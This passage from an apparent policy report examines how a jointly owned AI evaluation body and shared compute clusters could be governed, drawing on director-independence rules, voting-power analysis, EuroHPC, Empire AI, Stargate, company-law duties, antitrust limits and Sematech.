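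Shares are probably the most common financial tie to AI labs. A former researcher with $2 million of stock in a lab would lose $100,000, perhaps more than her annual fee as a director, if an unfavourable test result cut the share price by 5 per cent. Stock in a competitor would give her a reason to want an unfavourable result. A blind trust does little good until the trustee sells the shares, because the director knows what she put in. It is simpler to require directors to sell their shares before they join the board, and to exclude those who cannot.

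A ban on every indirect holding would rule out almost anyone with a pension. If 5 per cent of an index fund is in Google's parent company, a director with $1 million in the fund indirectly holds $50,000 of its shares. A sensible rule might allow diversified funds that the director does not manage and ban stakes in venture funds that hold only a few companies.

Research grants are harder to judge because the money usually goes to a university. Suppose a lab gives $5 million to a professor's research group at a university with an income of $3 billion. The grant is less than 0.2 per cent of that income, so it would not count under a test of the lab's importance to her employer, even though it might pay for half of her team. The test should compare the money with her group's budget, and it should count free computing credit as money, since many academics cannot study large models without it.

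Waiting periods should also apply after a director leaves. A lab can influence a director by offering her a future job as easily as by threatening her seat. Barring her from working for any owner for two years after her term would make such an offer much less valuable. It would also shrink the pool of candidates, particularly among younger researchers who expect to return to industry, so the body may have to pay directors during the waiting period.

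### Terms, removal and pay

The exchange shortened its directors' terms from two years to one, according to a notice by the SEC (2004). Annual elections make it easier to remove a director who neglects her duties, which was a reasonable priority after the Grasso affair. The greater danger for an evaluation body is that its owners will use an election to punish directors for an unwelcome verdict. A single nonrenewable term of five or six years removes that opportunity. Staggering the terms so that one or two seats fall vacant each year would keep experienced people on the board.

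A long term protects a director only if the owners cannot end it early. English company law lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority, even if her contract says otherwise. Delaware law lets shareholders do so without giving a reason, unless the company staggers its directors' terms or has certain voting rules. Founders who want to protect the independent directors therefore have to consider these removal rules when choosing a legal form. They could, for instance, give a separate foundation the votes on independent seats.

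"Removal for cause" means that a director can lose her seat only for listed reasons, such as missing half the meetings, leaking secrets or hiding a tie to a lab. Voting against an owner would not be one of them. The list should include poor attendance, given how the exchange filled its pay committee. Someone other than the owners, perhaps the remaining independent directors or an arbitrator, has to decide whether a reason applies.

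Contract may protect directors from removal better than statute. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allowed the SEC to remove PCAOB members only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down that protection because the president could not freely remove SEC commissioners either. The ruling concerned officials who exercise federal power, so it would not stop the founders of a private body from writing similar protection into its constitution.

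Pay can undermine these protections. If the owner directors vote on the independent directors' fees each year, they can cut the fees after a result they dislike. The fees should stay fixed for the whole term, with automatic increases for inflation. They should also be moderate, because a professor who earns $200,000 and collects another $400,000 as a director might be reluctant to resign in protest, even if nobody could dismiss her.

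The chief executive's bonus needs as much attention as her salary. A bonus for finishing reviews within 30 days would reward her for hurrying the testers, and a bonus for keeping members satisfied would reward her for passing their models. A committee of independent directors should set her goals as well as her pay, and publish both. Donaldson thought Grasso's pay would probably never have risen so high if more people had known about it.

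### The officers

Many commenters to the SEC on the exchange's reform wanted to limit its top officer's powers. Some objected that the same person could still be chairman and chief executive. The chairman runs the board's meetings and, in many bodies, breaks ties. If one of the five independents on the board of nine is ill, the vote may end four to four. An independent chair therefore protects the independents' majority, because an owner director in the chair could break the tie in the owners' favor.

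The SEC let the exchange combine the posts of chairman and chief executive as long as a "lead director" ran the sessions that excluded the chief executive. The exchange split the posts in January 2004, when John Thain became chief executive and Reed stayed on as chairman. A lead director was a weaker safeguard than separate posts, because a combined chairman and chief executive would still have run every other meeting.

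The head of testing at an evaluation body would be in a similar position to the exchange's chief regulatory officer. At the exchange, the board appointed this officer, and a committee of independent directors set the regulatory budget, plan and staffing. The committee also recommended the pay of senior regulatory staff and any personnel action against them. The chief executive's administrative policies applied to the regulatory officer only if the committee agreed. Without a similar rule, a manager who could not dismiss the head of testing could still freeze her hiring or refuse her travel.

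In 2005 the exchange also barred the chief executive from calling for a review of any disciplinary decision and from taking part when the board reviewed one. The equivalent at SAFA would be to bar the chief executive from reopening or editing the head of testing's findings. Only the independent committee could dismiss the head of testing, and it would have to hear her side first and give written reasons. She would still need the chief executive for ordinary services such as payroll and office space, so the separation can never be complete.

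If regulation moves into a separate company, someone must also choose that company's directors. When the New York Stock Exchange became part of a listed group in 2006, it moved regulation into a subsidiary, NYSE Regulation. The subsidiary's draft by-laws gave the parent company's directors a majority on its board. The exchange amended them to make those directors a minority, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, Inc.; Order Granting Approval* (2006). Without the amendment, the same directors would have overseen both the exchange's profits and its regulation.

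Staff on loan from the owners know the subject, cost the body little and can start at once. INPO has used them successfully, but an engineer on loan from OpenAI to SAFA would face stronger pressures than one from a local electricity monopoly. She would expect to return to OpenAI, which would give her a reason to go easy on its models, and she might be harsh on Google's or learn too much about them.

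With only three founders, a rule barring loaned staff from testing their own employer's model or a rival's would leave them nothing to test. They could still build software tools, write test methods and train the permanent staff. The body should limit how many loaned staff it takes. If eight of its 20 testers were on loan and a lab recalled three of them after an unfavourable report, the body would lose 15 per cent of its testing staff even if no one cut its budget. Permanent staff who gave up their jobs at a lab to join would be safer, provided they sold their shares in it.

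### The posts at SAFA

Asianet Newsable lists the people whom SAFA's founders were considering for its top posts, as The Information reported in September 2026:

| Post | People reportedly considered |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office under President Biden |
| Chair | Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
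| Scientific adviser | Beth Barnes, founder and chief executive of METR; Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI and a board member of OpenAI's foundation |

According to 李, some of these people had not been formally approached, and it was unclear whether all were still under consideration. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan about the job of chief executive, and ETV Bharat adds that they had also contacted Prabhakar. The founders do not appear to have announced any appointment by early December.

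The tests of independence apply to whoever takes these posts. A chief executive is part of the management but can still be independent of the labs. She would have to sell any shares in them, including stakes held through venture funds, and agree not to join one for some time after leaving. Recent government service is not a tie to a lab, but it could affect whether the next administration trusts the body. That is a reason to let independent directors of varied political backgrounds choose who fills these posts.

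The chair needs the strictest independence test because the chair has the casting vote and controls the agenda. Occasional recusal would not be enough for a chair with a stake in a lab. Interests in private funds can take years to sell, so the founders would have to settle the matter before the appointment.

The rules might not cover the scientific adviser, because an adviser is not a director and may have no vote. But the adviser could still influence directors without a technical background. An adviser who also led an organisation that tests models would help write the standards by which SAFA accredits that organisation and its competitors. An adviser who sat on the board of a lab, or of a foundation that controls a lab, would owe a legal duty to a body with an interest in SAFA's decisions. The founders could require the adviser to give up such posts. If the best scientists would not accept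 that condition, the founders could instead keep the adviser out of decisions on accreditation and individual models, and publish the advice.

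## How owners of different size share votes and computing capacity

Even when a board has an independent majority, the owners still decide the reserved matters, and they are rarely all the same size. The founders therefore have to decide how much each owner's vote counts. In a compute body, they also have to decide what share of the capacity each owner gets, which need not match its share of the votes.

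### Four ways to count votes

Under one owner, one vote, the smallest owner has as much say as the largest. Founders can instead weight votes by how much money each owner has paid in, or by how much each uses the service, as SWIFT does through its shares. Under a double majority, a proposal needs two kinds of support, such as more than half of the owners and owners who paid in more than half of the money.

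Suppose four labs own a cluster. Lab A paid 40 per cent of the cost, B 30, C 20 and D 10. Last year A used 25 per cent of the computing time, B 15, C 40 and D 20. The table shows which groups could pass a proposal if every rule requires more than half.

| Labs in favour | One owner, one vote | Votes by money | Votes by use | Majority of owners and of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Fails (2 of 4) | Passes (70%) | Fails (40%) | Fails |
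| C and D | Fails (2 of 4) | Fails (30%) | Passes (60%) | Fails |
| B, C and D | Passes (3 of 4) | Passes (60%) | Passes (75%) | Passes |

Votes based on financial contribution suit a compute body fairly well, because the labs that would lose the most from a bad purchase have the most say over it. Votes based on use are riskier there, because if the board influences who gets computing time, a lab that wins extra time this year also gets more votes next year. In an evaluation body, votes based on use would give the most power to the lab that submits the most models. An evaluation body could instead charge its members by revenue and still give them equal votes.

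### Why vote shares mislead

A lab's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a better measure, which counts the coalitions in which a given member is decisive, meaning that the coalition has enough votes to pass a proposal but would lose without that member. If the four labs have votes in proportion to the money they contribute, the counts are as follows.

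| Coalition | Votes | Decisive labs if more than 50% is needed | Decisive labs if 75% is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B | Coalition loses |
| A, C | 60 | A, C | Coalition loses |
| A, B, C | 90 | A | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C | Coalition loses |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D | Coalition loses |
| All four | 100 | None | A, B |
| Times decisive (A, B, C, D) | | 5, 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1, 1 |

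When a proposal needs more than half of the votes, B has no more power than C, although B paid 50% more. C is decisive in as many coalitions as B.

At a 75 per cent threshold, A and B each hold a veto, because the other three have only 60 votes without A and 70 without B. C now has no more power than D, although it paid twice as much. The higher threshold also makes proposals harder to pass. Of the 16 ways the four labs can divide into supporters and opponents, seven pass a proposal at more than half and three at 75 per cent.

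A member can have votes but no power. Banzhaf found that the three members with the fewest votes on the county board of Nassau, New York, could never change a result.

The measure treats every coalition as equally likely, which is rarely true of companies. Suppose D rents most of its other computing from A and always votes with A. Together they have 50 votes, so B and C cannot pass anything without them, while A and D need only one of the other two. Founders should do this calculation for likely alliances as well as separate owners, and repeat it whenever a member joins or a share changes.

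### EuroHPC's votes and machine time

EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, combines several of these rules. Its 2021 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, lists the Union and 29 countries as members and allows four more countries to join if they meet a condition. The European Commission represents the Union on the governing board, and each country has one representative. Two industry associations are members without a vote. The board must seek consensus before it votes. The Union holds half of the votes and must cast them as a block. How the countries divide the other half depends on the decision.

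| Decision | How the countries' half is divided | What a proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, such as staff, new members and the executive director | Equally | The Union and at least half of the countries' votes |
| Planning purchases and choosing host sites | Among EU member states only | The Union and at least 55% of those states, with at least 65% of their population |
| Buying, selling or closing a particular machine | By what each country has committed to that machine | At least 75% of all votes |

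The Union can therefore veto any decision but cannot pass one alone. The double majority in the middle row protects small states, because any 13 of the 27 member states can block a plan whatever their population, and large ones, because Germany, France and Italy together have enough people to block it.

The rule for individual machines gives the largest national payer a great deal of power. Suppose a host country pays 60 per cent of the national contribution and three partners together pay the other 40 per cent. The Union then has 50 votes, the host 30 and the partners 20. The Union and the host have 80 votes together, enough to pass any proposal. The Union and the partners have 70, which is too few, so the partners' votes can never change the result.

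Computing time is divided more closely in line with funding than votes are. For the largest machines, the Union's share of the time is proportional to its share of the total cost, including running costs, up to a limit of half. The host country, or the group of countries that paid, gets the rest and divides it by agreement. The three partners could therefore have no power over the sale of a machine and still receive a fair share of its time. Commercial users can buy up to a fifth of the Union's time at market prices, which is at most a tenth of the machine's total time.

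The EU wrote different rules for AI gigafactories, sites large enough to train and run very large AI models. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU pays up to 17 per cent of the cost of building the computing infrastructure, and participating countries at least match that. A consortium, which may include the companies that supply the equipment, pays the rest and all the running costs. The EU can either own its part of the machines or use the same amount to buy computing time in advance.

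The Union and the countries receive computing time in proportion to their share of the construction cost alone. Suppose a site costs €4 billion to build and €2 billion to run over five years. If they pay 34 per cent of the construction cost, they contribute €1.36 billion of the €6 billion total, or about 23 per cent, and get 34 per cent of the time.

The consortium manages the site but needs prior approval from a body of its public funders for three kinds of decision: access agreements with foreign organisations that might threaten the Union's interests, major changes in ownership or finances, and a significant change of purpose. Reserving these matters is sensible because it protects a minority investor without involving it in daily management.

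It is too early to say how well the rules work. The call for bids closed on 12 November 2026, and EuroHPC expects to choose up to seven projects by early 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The programme is supposed to reach €30 billion, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) puts the money committed at launch at only about €1 billion. That is the most EU funds could pay all seven projects in their first phase.

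### Breaking a deadlock

Every reserved matter is also a decision that a veto can freeze. If the four labs need 75 per cent to expand the cluster, and B has plenty of computing elsewhere, B can stop the expansion by doing nothing. Founders usually agree on a procedure in advance, often with steps like these:

1. The dispute goes to the owners' chief executives, who have to meet within a fixed time.
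2. An outside expert settles questions that have a technical or financial answer, such as the value of used chips.
3. Meanwhile, last year's budget continues, adjusted for inflation, so that the staff get paid and the machines keep running.
4. Owners that still want the project may go ahead at their own expense.

Oil companies have long used the last step. If one partner in an oilfield refuses to drill a well, the others can drill it at their own risk and keep most or all of the early revenue. A compute body could do the same by letting A, C and D buy new machines that only they can use. EuroHPC's rule of separate votes for each machine has a similar effect.

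The labs could also pool the new machines and adjust everyone's share. Suppose the cluster is worth $1 billion and the other three labs add $200 million without B. B's $300 million stake is now 25 per cent of $1.2 billion. Its share of the computing time falls by a sixth, but it also loses its veto, because the other three now have exactly 75 per cent. B would therefore resist the change much more than its smaller share of computing time would explain. The labs would also argue about what the old machines were worth.

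As a last resort, a buy-sell clause can end the partnership. One owner names a price, and the other must either sell its stake at that price or buy the first owner's stake at the same rate. This choice is supposed to keep the price fair, but the clause favours the richer owner. Suppose a body is worth $1 billion and its two owners hold 80 and 20 per cent. The larger owner names a price that values the whole body at $800 million. The smaller owner could profit by buying the other stake for $640 million, but if it cannot raise the money, it has to sell its $200 million stake for $160 million.

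A buy-sell clause is unsuitable for an evaluation body, because the owner that bought out the others would own the body that evaluates its rivals. The founders need a default outcome for deadlocks instead. For example, if they cannot agree on a new safety threshold, the old one could stay in force or the independent directors could set the new one.

### Leaving

A EuroHPC member can leave with six months' notice, but it must still meet any obligations that EuroHPC approved or took on before the notice. If a member stops paying, it loses its votes until it catches up, and the board can expel it. The other members do not have to make up the missing money. Countries that helped pay for machines under the original 2018 regulation and later left keep their votes on those machines.

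Private owners also have to decide what a departing member takes with it. Suppose C paid $200 million towards a $1 billion cluster and the chips lose their value evenly over four years. If C leaves after two years, its stake is worth $100 million, and the others have to pay that sum for capacity they may not want. They could pay in instalments, or let C sell its stake to a buyer they approve. Alternatively, they could follow the gigafactory rules, under which the consortium takes over the Union's part of the machines and converts their remaining value into computing time for the Union. A departing lab might prefer this because it would need somewhere to run its models while it found another supplier.

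An easy exit can also make borrowing harder. If the owners borrowed to buy the machines, the lender will probably want each owner's guarantee to last until the loan is repaid.

### Five arrangements compared

The table sets EuroHPC beside three other compute bodies. EuroHPC has two rows because its gigafactories follow different rules from its supercomputers.

| Body | Owners or members | Board | Operator | Who gets the capacity | State in early December 2026 |
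|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers | The EU and participating countries | One representative each; the board elects its chair | A host centre for each machine | The EU by its payment, up to half; the host country or countries get the rest | In operation |
| EuroHPC gigafactories | A consortium; the EU may own up to 17% of the machines | Set by agreement for each site, with a public body that can veto some changes | The consortium | Public funders by their share of construction costs; the consortium gets the rest | Bids closed, awards expected by early 2027 |
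| Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center | Universities | Representatives of the universities | Its own staff | Each university houses its own machines | Open since 2012 |
| Empire AI | Ten New York universities and research institutions | Chaired by a donor, Tom Secunda | Its own staff, on a state university campus | Researchers at the member institutions | Second machine running, permanent centre under construction |
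| Stargate, as announced in 2025 | SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX | Chaired by SoftBank's Masayoshi Son | OpenAI | OpenAI | Joint company reportedly shelved |

EuroHPC has produced working machines despite its complicated voting. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places JUPITER, its machine in Germany, among the ten most powerful in the world, and a second system of the same class is due in 2027. However, taxpayers pay much of the cost, and the member countries do not compete with each other to sell AI models.

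The Massachusetts centre avoids most disputes over allocation because its founders share a building, power and cooling but keep most computers separate. Boston University, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and the University of Massachusetts founded it in Holyoke. Each university installs its own computers and decides who uses them, although some also run clusters together. Rival labs that copied this design would have far less to vote on, but none could borrow the whole site for a large training run.

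Empire AI's members share the machines themselves. The consortium began with seven members and more than $400 million in promised funding, including $275 million from the state (New York Governor's Office's *Empire AI Consortium to Make NYS a Global Leader in AI*). Three more institutions have since joined, and the total has passed $500 million, with up to $340 million in state capital funding (New York Governor's Office's *$40 Million to Launch Empire AI Beta Supercomputer*). The second machine went into service in August 2026 (New York Governor's Office's *Expanding Access to Academic Research*), and the groundbreaking for a permanent centre at the University at Buffalo followed in November (WXXI News' *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (2026)).

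The New York Governor's Office's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* describes Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, as Empire AI's independent chair. He also led the donors who gave $30 million to a new AI research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), a consortium member. The centre will evaluate the safety of advanced AI systems on Empire AI's machines (ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026)). Secunda has no obvious financial interest in who gets the machines, but he would be in an awkward position if the Binghamton centre and another member needed them at the same time.

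Stargate shows how hard it can be for companies to share control of a project even when only one of them will use it. SoftBank Group's *Announcing The Stargate Project* described a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in infrastructure for OpenAI. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* reports that more than a year later the joint company had no staff and was developing no data centres, because OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank could not agree on their roles or the structure. Its account relies on The Information's unnamed sources, and all three companies declined to comment.

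Contracts between pairs of companies replaced the joint company. OpenAI and Oracle agreed on 4.5 gigawatts of capacity and reportedly share the cost of delays and overruns. At a site in Texas, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy owns and develops the data centre, while OpenAI leases it and controls the design. According to SB Energy (2026), OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, so OpenAI now owns shares in the company it leases from. In August, OpenAI leased a far larger site, of 10 gigawatts, from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). For a single user, a lease seems to have been easier to agree on than a shared board.

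### When every owner wants the machines at once

The simplest way to divide a busy cluster is to guarantee each owner its share. If the four labs' cluster can do 100 units of work a week, A can always use 40 and D can always use 10. But in a week when D needs only 2, the other 8 go unused. A tenth of the cluster may also be too small for D to train a large model on.

The labs could take turns with the whole cluster instead. D would get it for about 36 days a year, the same total computing time as a tenth of the cluster all year, and could train a much larger model in that time. But if D's turn comes last, it waits almost eleven months while its rivals train and release theirs. The labs could draw lots for the order and rotate it every year. They could also auction the early turns, though the richest lab would probably win them.

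A queue wastes less capacity, but first come, first served rewards whoever submits the most jobs. Many research clusters use a fair-share queue, which lowers an owner's priority as it uses more than its share. One formula, long available in the scheduling software Slurm, is

priority = 2^(−U/S)

where U is the owner's share of recent use and S is the share it is entitled to. If A has recently used 60 per cent of the cluster and is entitled to 40, its priority is 2^(−1.5), or about 0.35. If D has used 5 per cent and is entitled to 10, its priority is about 0.71, so its next job goes ahead of A's. Older use gradually counts for less. This works well for thousands of small jobs. It works badly for a training run that occupies most of the cluster for two months, unless the software can save the run's progress and pause it.

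Owners can also trade time they do not need. D could sell its 8 spare units, which would earn it money and keep the machines busy. If D sold them directly to A, a rival would learn that D was not training anything that week. The body's staff could instead buy the time at a published price and offer it to the other owners without naming the seller, although with only four labs the buyers might still guess who it was.

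Most compute bodies will need to combine several ways of allocating capacity. A reasonable mixture for rival labs would guarantee each lab about two thirds of its share, put the rest in a fair-share queue and reserve a few weeks a year for large runs. The guarantee lets every lab plan, and the queue absorbs sudden demand.

### The owner that runs the site

A large owner that also operates the site can get a larger share of its capacity than its share of the votes. Suppose A, with 40 per cent of the votes, runs the four labs' cluster. Maintenance takes 5 of the 100 units in a week, and D leaves 8 of its units unused. Neutral staff would spread the maintenance in proportion to shares and offer the spare units to A, B and C on the same basis. A would get 38 units plus about 3.6 of the spare ones, or about 41.6 in all. If A's engineers schedule the maintenance during the other labs' time and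 are the first to notice the spare units, A can use 48 units without any vote, about half of all the work the cluster does that week.

The operator also has subtler advantages. It can choose chips and networking that suit its own software, or give its own jobs the most reliable machines. It knows what is in the queue, and its engineers are nearby when something breaks. Some benefits are harmless because they take no computing time from other members. For example, the University at Buffalo will heat some of its buildings with warmth from Empire AI's computers, according to WXXI News.

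The American electricity industry has had the same problem. In 1996 the federal energy regulator ordered utilities that owned power lines to carry competitors' electricity on the terms they gave themselves. Equal treatment was hard to enforce while the utilities' own staff ran the lines, and three years later the regulator concluded that utilities still had opportunities to favour their own power plants. It encouraged them to hand control of the lines to independent regional operators.

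A compute body owned by rivals should therefore employ its own operators or hire a contractor that none of them owns. It should publish its scheduling rules and let an outside auditor check the logs against them. EuroHPC leaves the operation of each machine to a host centre, but the centre must have a certified procedure for auditing costs and computing time, report to the governing board every January, and give all users in the same category the same quality of service. If a gigafactory consortium includes an equipment supplier, the agreement with the consortium must include extra safeguards against conflicts of interest.

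Owners also need somewhere to complain. The European Ombudsman can examine complaints about EuroHPC's decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes under its agreements with host centres. Neither the Ombudsman nor the court is fast enough for a lab that is missing computing time this week. EuroHPC itself is not liable for damage that a host centre causes in running a machine, so a user who loses work there may have to claim compensation from the centre. Rival labs could appoint an independent engineer who must rule on scheduling complaints within two days, with an appeal to an arbitrator. The engineer should be able to replace lost time from the operator's share, because money may not help a lab that cannot rent the same machines elsewhere.

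## What directors from rival firms may see and vote on

A neutral operator can stop one lab from taking the others' computing time, but employees of rival labs would still sit on the joint body's board. They could learn about each other's unreleased models and vote on decisions about them. Company law gives some protection, because a director appointed by an owner must act in the body's interest even when her employer wants something else.

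### The duty to the joint body

Delaware's courts do not relax this duty for people who hold two posts. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.* (1983). Signal owned 50.5 per cent of UOP and had chosen six of its 13 directors. Two Signal officers who sat on both boards used UOP's own information to study whether Signal should buy the rest of the company, and concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal's senior managers saw the study, but UOP's other directors did not. Signal then offered $21, and UOP's minority shareholders approved the deal without knowing that Signal could have paid $3 more. The higher price would have given them about another $17 million.

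The court ruled that the deal was unfair to the minority shareholders, and that a director who serves two companies owes each of them full loyalty. *What To Do About Informational Conflicts Involving Designated Directors* (Dearlove and Barrett, 2011) explains that this duty is the same even if one shareholder put the director on the board. Suppose an OpenAI employee on SAFA's board learned that Google's next model had failed a test and told OpenAI's sales team. She would harm SAFA much as the two officers harmed UOP, because Google would stop trusting SAFA with its models.

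A director can also break the duty by doing nothing. In *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (1959), a cooperative had founded a company with two textile experts, Meyer and Lucas, whose help it needed to get rayon licences. The cooperative held just over half the shares and named three of the five directors, all from its own board. After licensing ended in 1952, the cooperative's mill began to supply the cooperative's own sales department cheaply while quoting the company prices too high to accept. The three directors knew about this and said nothing while the company's business almost stopped.

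The House of Lords treated the three directors' silence as part of the cooperative's oppression of the minority. Lord Denning thought they could at least have protested, even if the cooperative was likely to ignore them. The House upheld an order that the cooperative buy the two men's shares for £3.75 each, some of which it had earlier tried to buy for about £1 each.

SAFA could decline in a similar way. The labs turned to it after their effort to set up a framework with the government stalled, and they might lose interest if public concern about AI faded. An owner director who knew that her lab planned to stop submitting models, and said nothing while SAFA hired staff to test them, would be in much the same position as the cooperative's directors. But Meyer and Lucas had a reason to sue because they had lost money, and none of SAFA's owners would have that reason if they all gained from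 its decline.

The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise independent judgement, so a Google employee on the board could not simply vote as Google told her. She may consider Google's interests if she honestly believes her decision is best for the body. She must also avoid situations in which her duty to the body could conflict with a duty to someone else. The other directors can authorise such a conflict, but her vote does not count, and she does not count towards the quorum, the minimum number of directors a meeting needs.

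Founders can loosen some of these duties. A Delaware corporation's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. It can also give up the corporation's claim to particular business opportunities, so a director appointed by an owner may take them to her employer. A limited liability company can remove the duty of loyalty altogether. Removing it is easier to defend in a shared data centre than in an evaluation body.

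### When the law bans shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. In 2026, the ban applies if each company has capital, surplus and undivided profits above $54,402,000 and sales in competition with the other of at least $5,440,200 (Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for HSR Act Filings and Interlocking Directorates Violations*). The Act also exempts cases where the competing sales are a small enough share of the companies' total sales.

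Employees of Google and OpenAI who sit on SAFA's board do not break this rule, because neither serves on the other company's board and SAFA sells no models. An independent director who sat on the boards of both labs would break it even if SAFA did not exist.

Selling to outsiders raises the risk that a compute body's directors also serve one of its competitors. Suppose Google and three other labs own a data centre and rent spare capacity to other customers for $40 million a year. The body would then compete with Google's cloud business, and a Google officer on its board could be serving two competitors. Google could name an employee who is neither an officer nor a director of Google, or the founders could forbid outside sales. A ban would solve the problem more completely but leave machines idle.

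When a director also serves on a competitor's board, the usual remedy is for the director to resign from one of the boards. In September 2025 the FTC announced that three directors of the care provider Sevita Health had left its board after the agency objected that they also served on the board of Beacon Specialized Living Services, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Announces Revised Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates*. Companies can also become competitors after they have appointed a director. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009, when both companies were selling phone software. A joint body should therefore check its directors' other posts every year and whenever it starts a new line of business.

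Even when Section 8 of the Clayton Act allows directors from rival firms to sit on the same board, what they agree to there can still violate the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade.

### Who votes on lab A's model

Most boards handle a conflict of interest by asking the director concerned to withdraw. The board of nine in the earlier example has one director from each of labs A to D, four independent directors and a chief executive who votes. Suppose A's new model needs approval from a majority of those voting, and the directors from B, C and D all vote against it because their labs would each gain from a delay.

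| Who withdraws | Votes left | Votes needed to approve | Support A needs from the independents and the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 5 | Four of the five |
| Only A's director | 8 | 5 | All five |
| All four owner directors | 5 | 3 | Three of the five |

The ordinary rule, under which only A's director withdraws, leaves A worse off than having no rule, because the one lab that wants the model released loses its vote while the three that do not keep theirs. If the model could go ahead unless the board objected, A's withdrawal would make no difference, because B, C and D would need two more votes to block it either way.

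Rivals may instead approve A's model in exchange for lenient votes on their own, and then A loses nothing by withdrawing. Either way, three of the votes depend more on the labs' commercial interests than on the test results.

It can also be hard to say which labs are rivals. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it would gain from an early Anthropic release as an investor and lose from it as a competitor. A rule that removes only the director whose employer made the model would let Google's director vote on Anthropic's models. The Canadian law firm Davies' *Governance Insights 2025* (2025) warns that a director's conflict can emerge subtly and advises boards to keep checking for one. It is simpler for an evaluation body to keep every owner director out of decisions about individual models.

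That leaves five voters, just enough for a quorum, since Delaware's default is a majority of the whole board, or five out of nine. If one independent director were ill, the board could not decide anything, and any of the five could block a release by not attending. If all five attended, three votes would decide whether a lab could sell a model worth billions of dollars, and one of the three might be the chief executive's.

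Delaware allows by-laws to lower the quorum to a third of the board, here three, but then two directors could decide. A better solution is a committee of five independent directors, with two reserves to replace absent members. If the chief executive gives up her vote to a fifth independent director, as the section on choosing directors suggested, the board already has those five.

Withdrawing should also mean more than not voting. The Signal officers on UOP's board abstained, but the minutes recorded that they would have voted yes. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) lists abstention among a director's defences, but Hunton's *For Directors in Delaware, Voting Abstention is Not Guaranteed Protection* reports that in *Harris v. Junger* (2022) a Delaware court found that a director who had abstained on a merger might still have breached his duties by helping to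 negotiate it. A's director should therefore not receive the papers, attend the discussion or lobby her colleagues about the model. A's engineers can submit their evidence in writing, as a non-member's engineers would.

General standards need a different rule, because every lab has an interest in them and the owner directors know the most about how a test would work. The owner directors could propose standards and improvements, discuss them, and vote, but adopting or loosening a standard would also require the support of most of the independent directors (three, if there are four).

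### What chipmakers would not share

Voting rules matter less if the owners share little information with the body. Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers founded in 1987, is an example of what competitors were prepared to share. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes its terms. Each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department paid just under half of the budget of roughly $200 million a year. Members lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff, for six to 30 months each. The by-laws barred Sematech from selling chips, so it did not compete with its owners.

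Sematech first planned to develop new manufacturing processes on its own production lines. But members were reluctant to reveal their processes, which largely determine how many of a chipmaker's chips work and what each one costs. Around 1990 Sematech moved towards paying equipment makers to build better machines, which could help every member without exposing anyone's process. These projects took about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million in 1989. Irwin and Klenow explain the change as an effort to strengthen American suppliers, so secrecy was probably only part of the reason.

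LSI Logic and Micron withdrew from Sematech in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that it had abandoned advanced manufacturing processes in favour of cash grants to equipment companies. Sematech also shared more with outsiders as it changed. It had at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any machines developed with its help, but it suspended that rule in late 1991 after heavy criticism.

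Irwin and Klenow studied whether Sematech led its members to spend more or less on research. Spending would rise if companies used the consortium to commit each other to research that each would otherwise leave to its rivals, and fall if they used it to avoid doing the same work 14 times.

Their model shows how large the fall could be. Suppose 14 equal members each sell $1 billion of chips a year and pay in $10 million, and the government doubles the total to $280 million. If a shared dollar is a tenth as useful to a member as a dollar of its own research, the member can cut its own research by $28 million and learn as much as before. Including its $10 million fee, its total spending falls by $18 million.

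Irwin and Klenow then compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between them. They estimated that Sematech led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. Members were paying Sematech about $100 million a year, so their own research would have fallen by roughly $400 million.

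The estimate is uncertain. The sample included only six of the 14 founders, because it left out companies such as IBM that were not mainly chipmakers, and two of the six left Sematech in 1992. Companies also chose whether to join, which makes it harder to separate Sematech's effect from other differences between members and non-members. Irwin and Klenow also asked the members about its effect. Of the five that replied, three said Sematech had not changed their total spending and two said it had let them spend less. An earlier study of Sematech's projects did not try to measure its effect on companies' own research, according to *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review.

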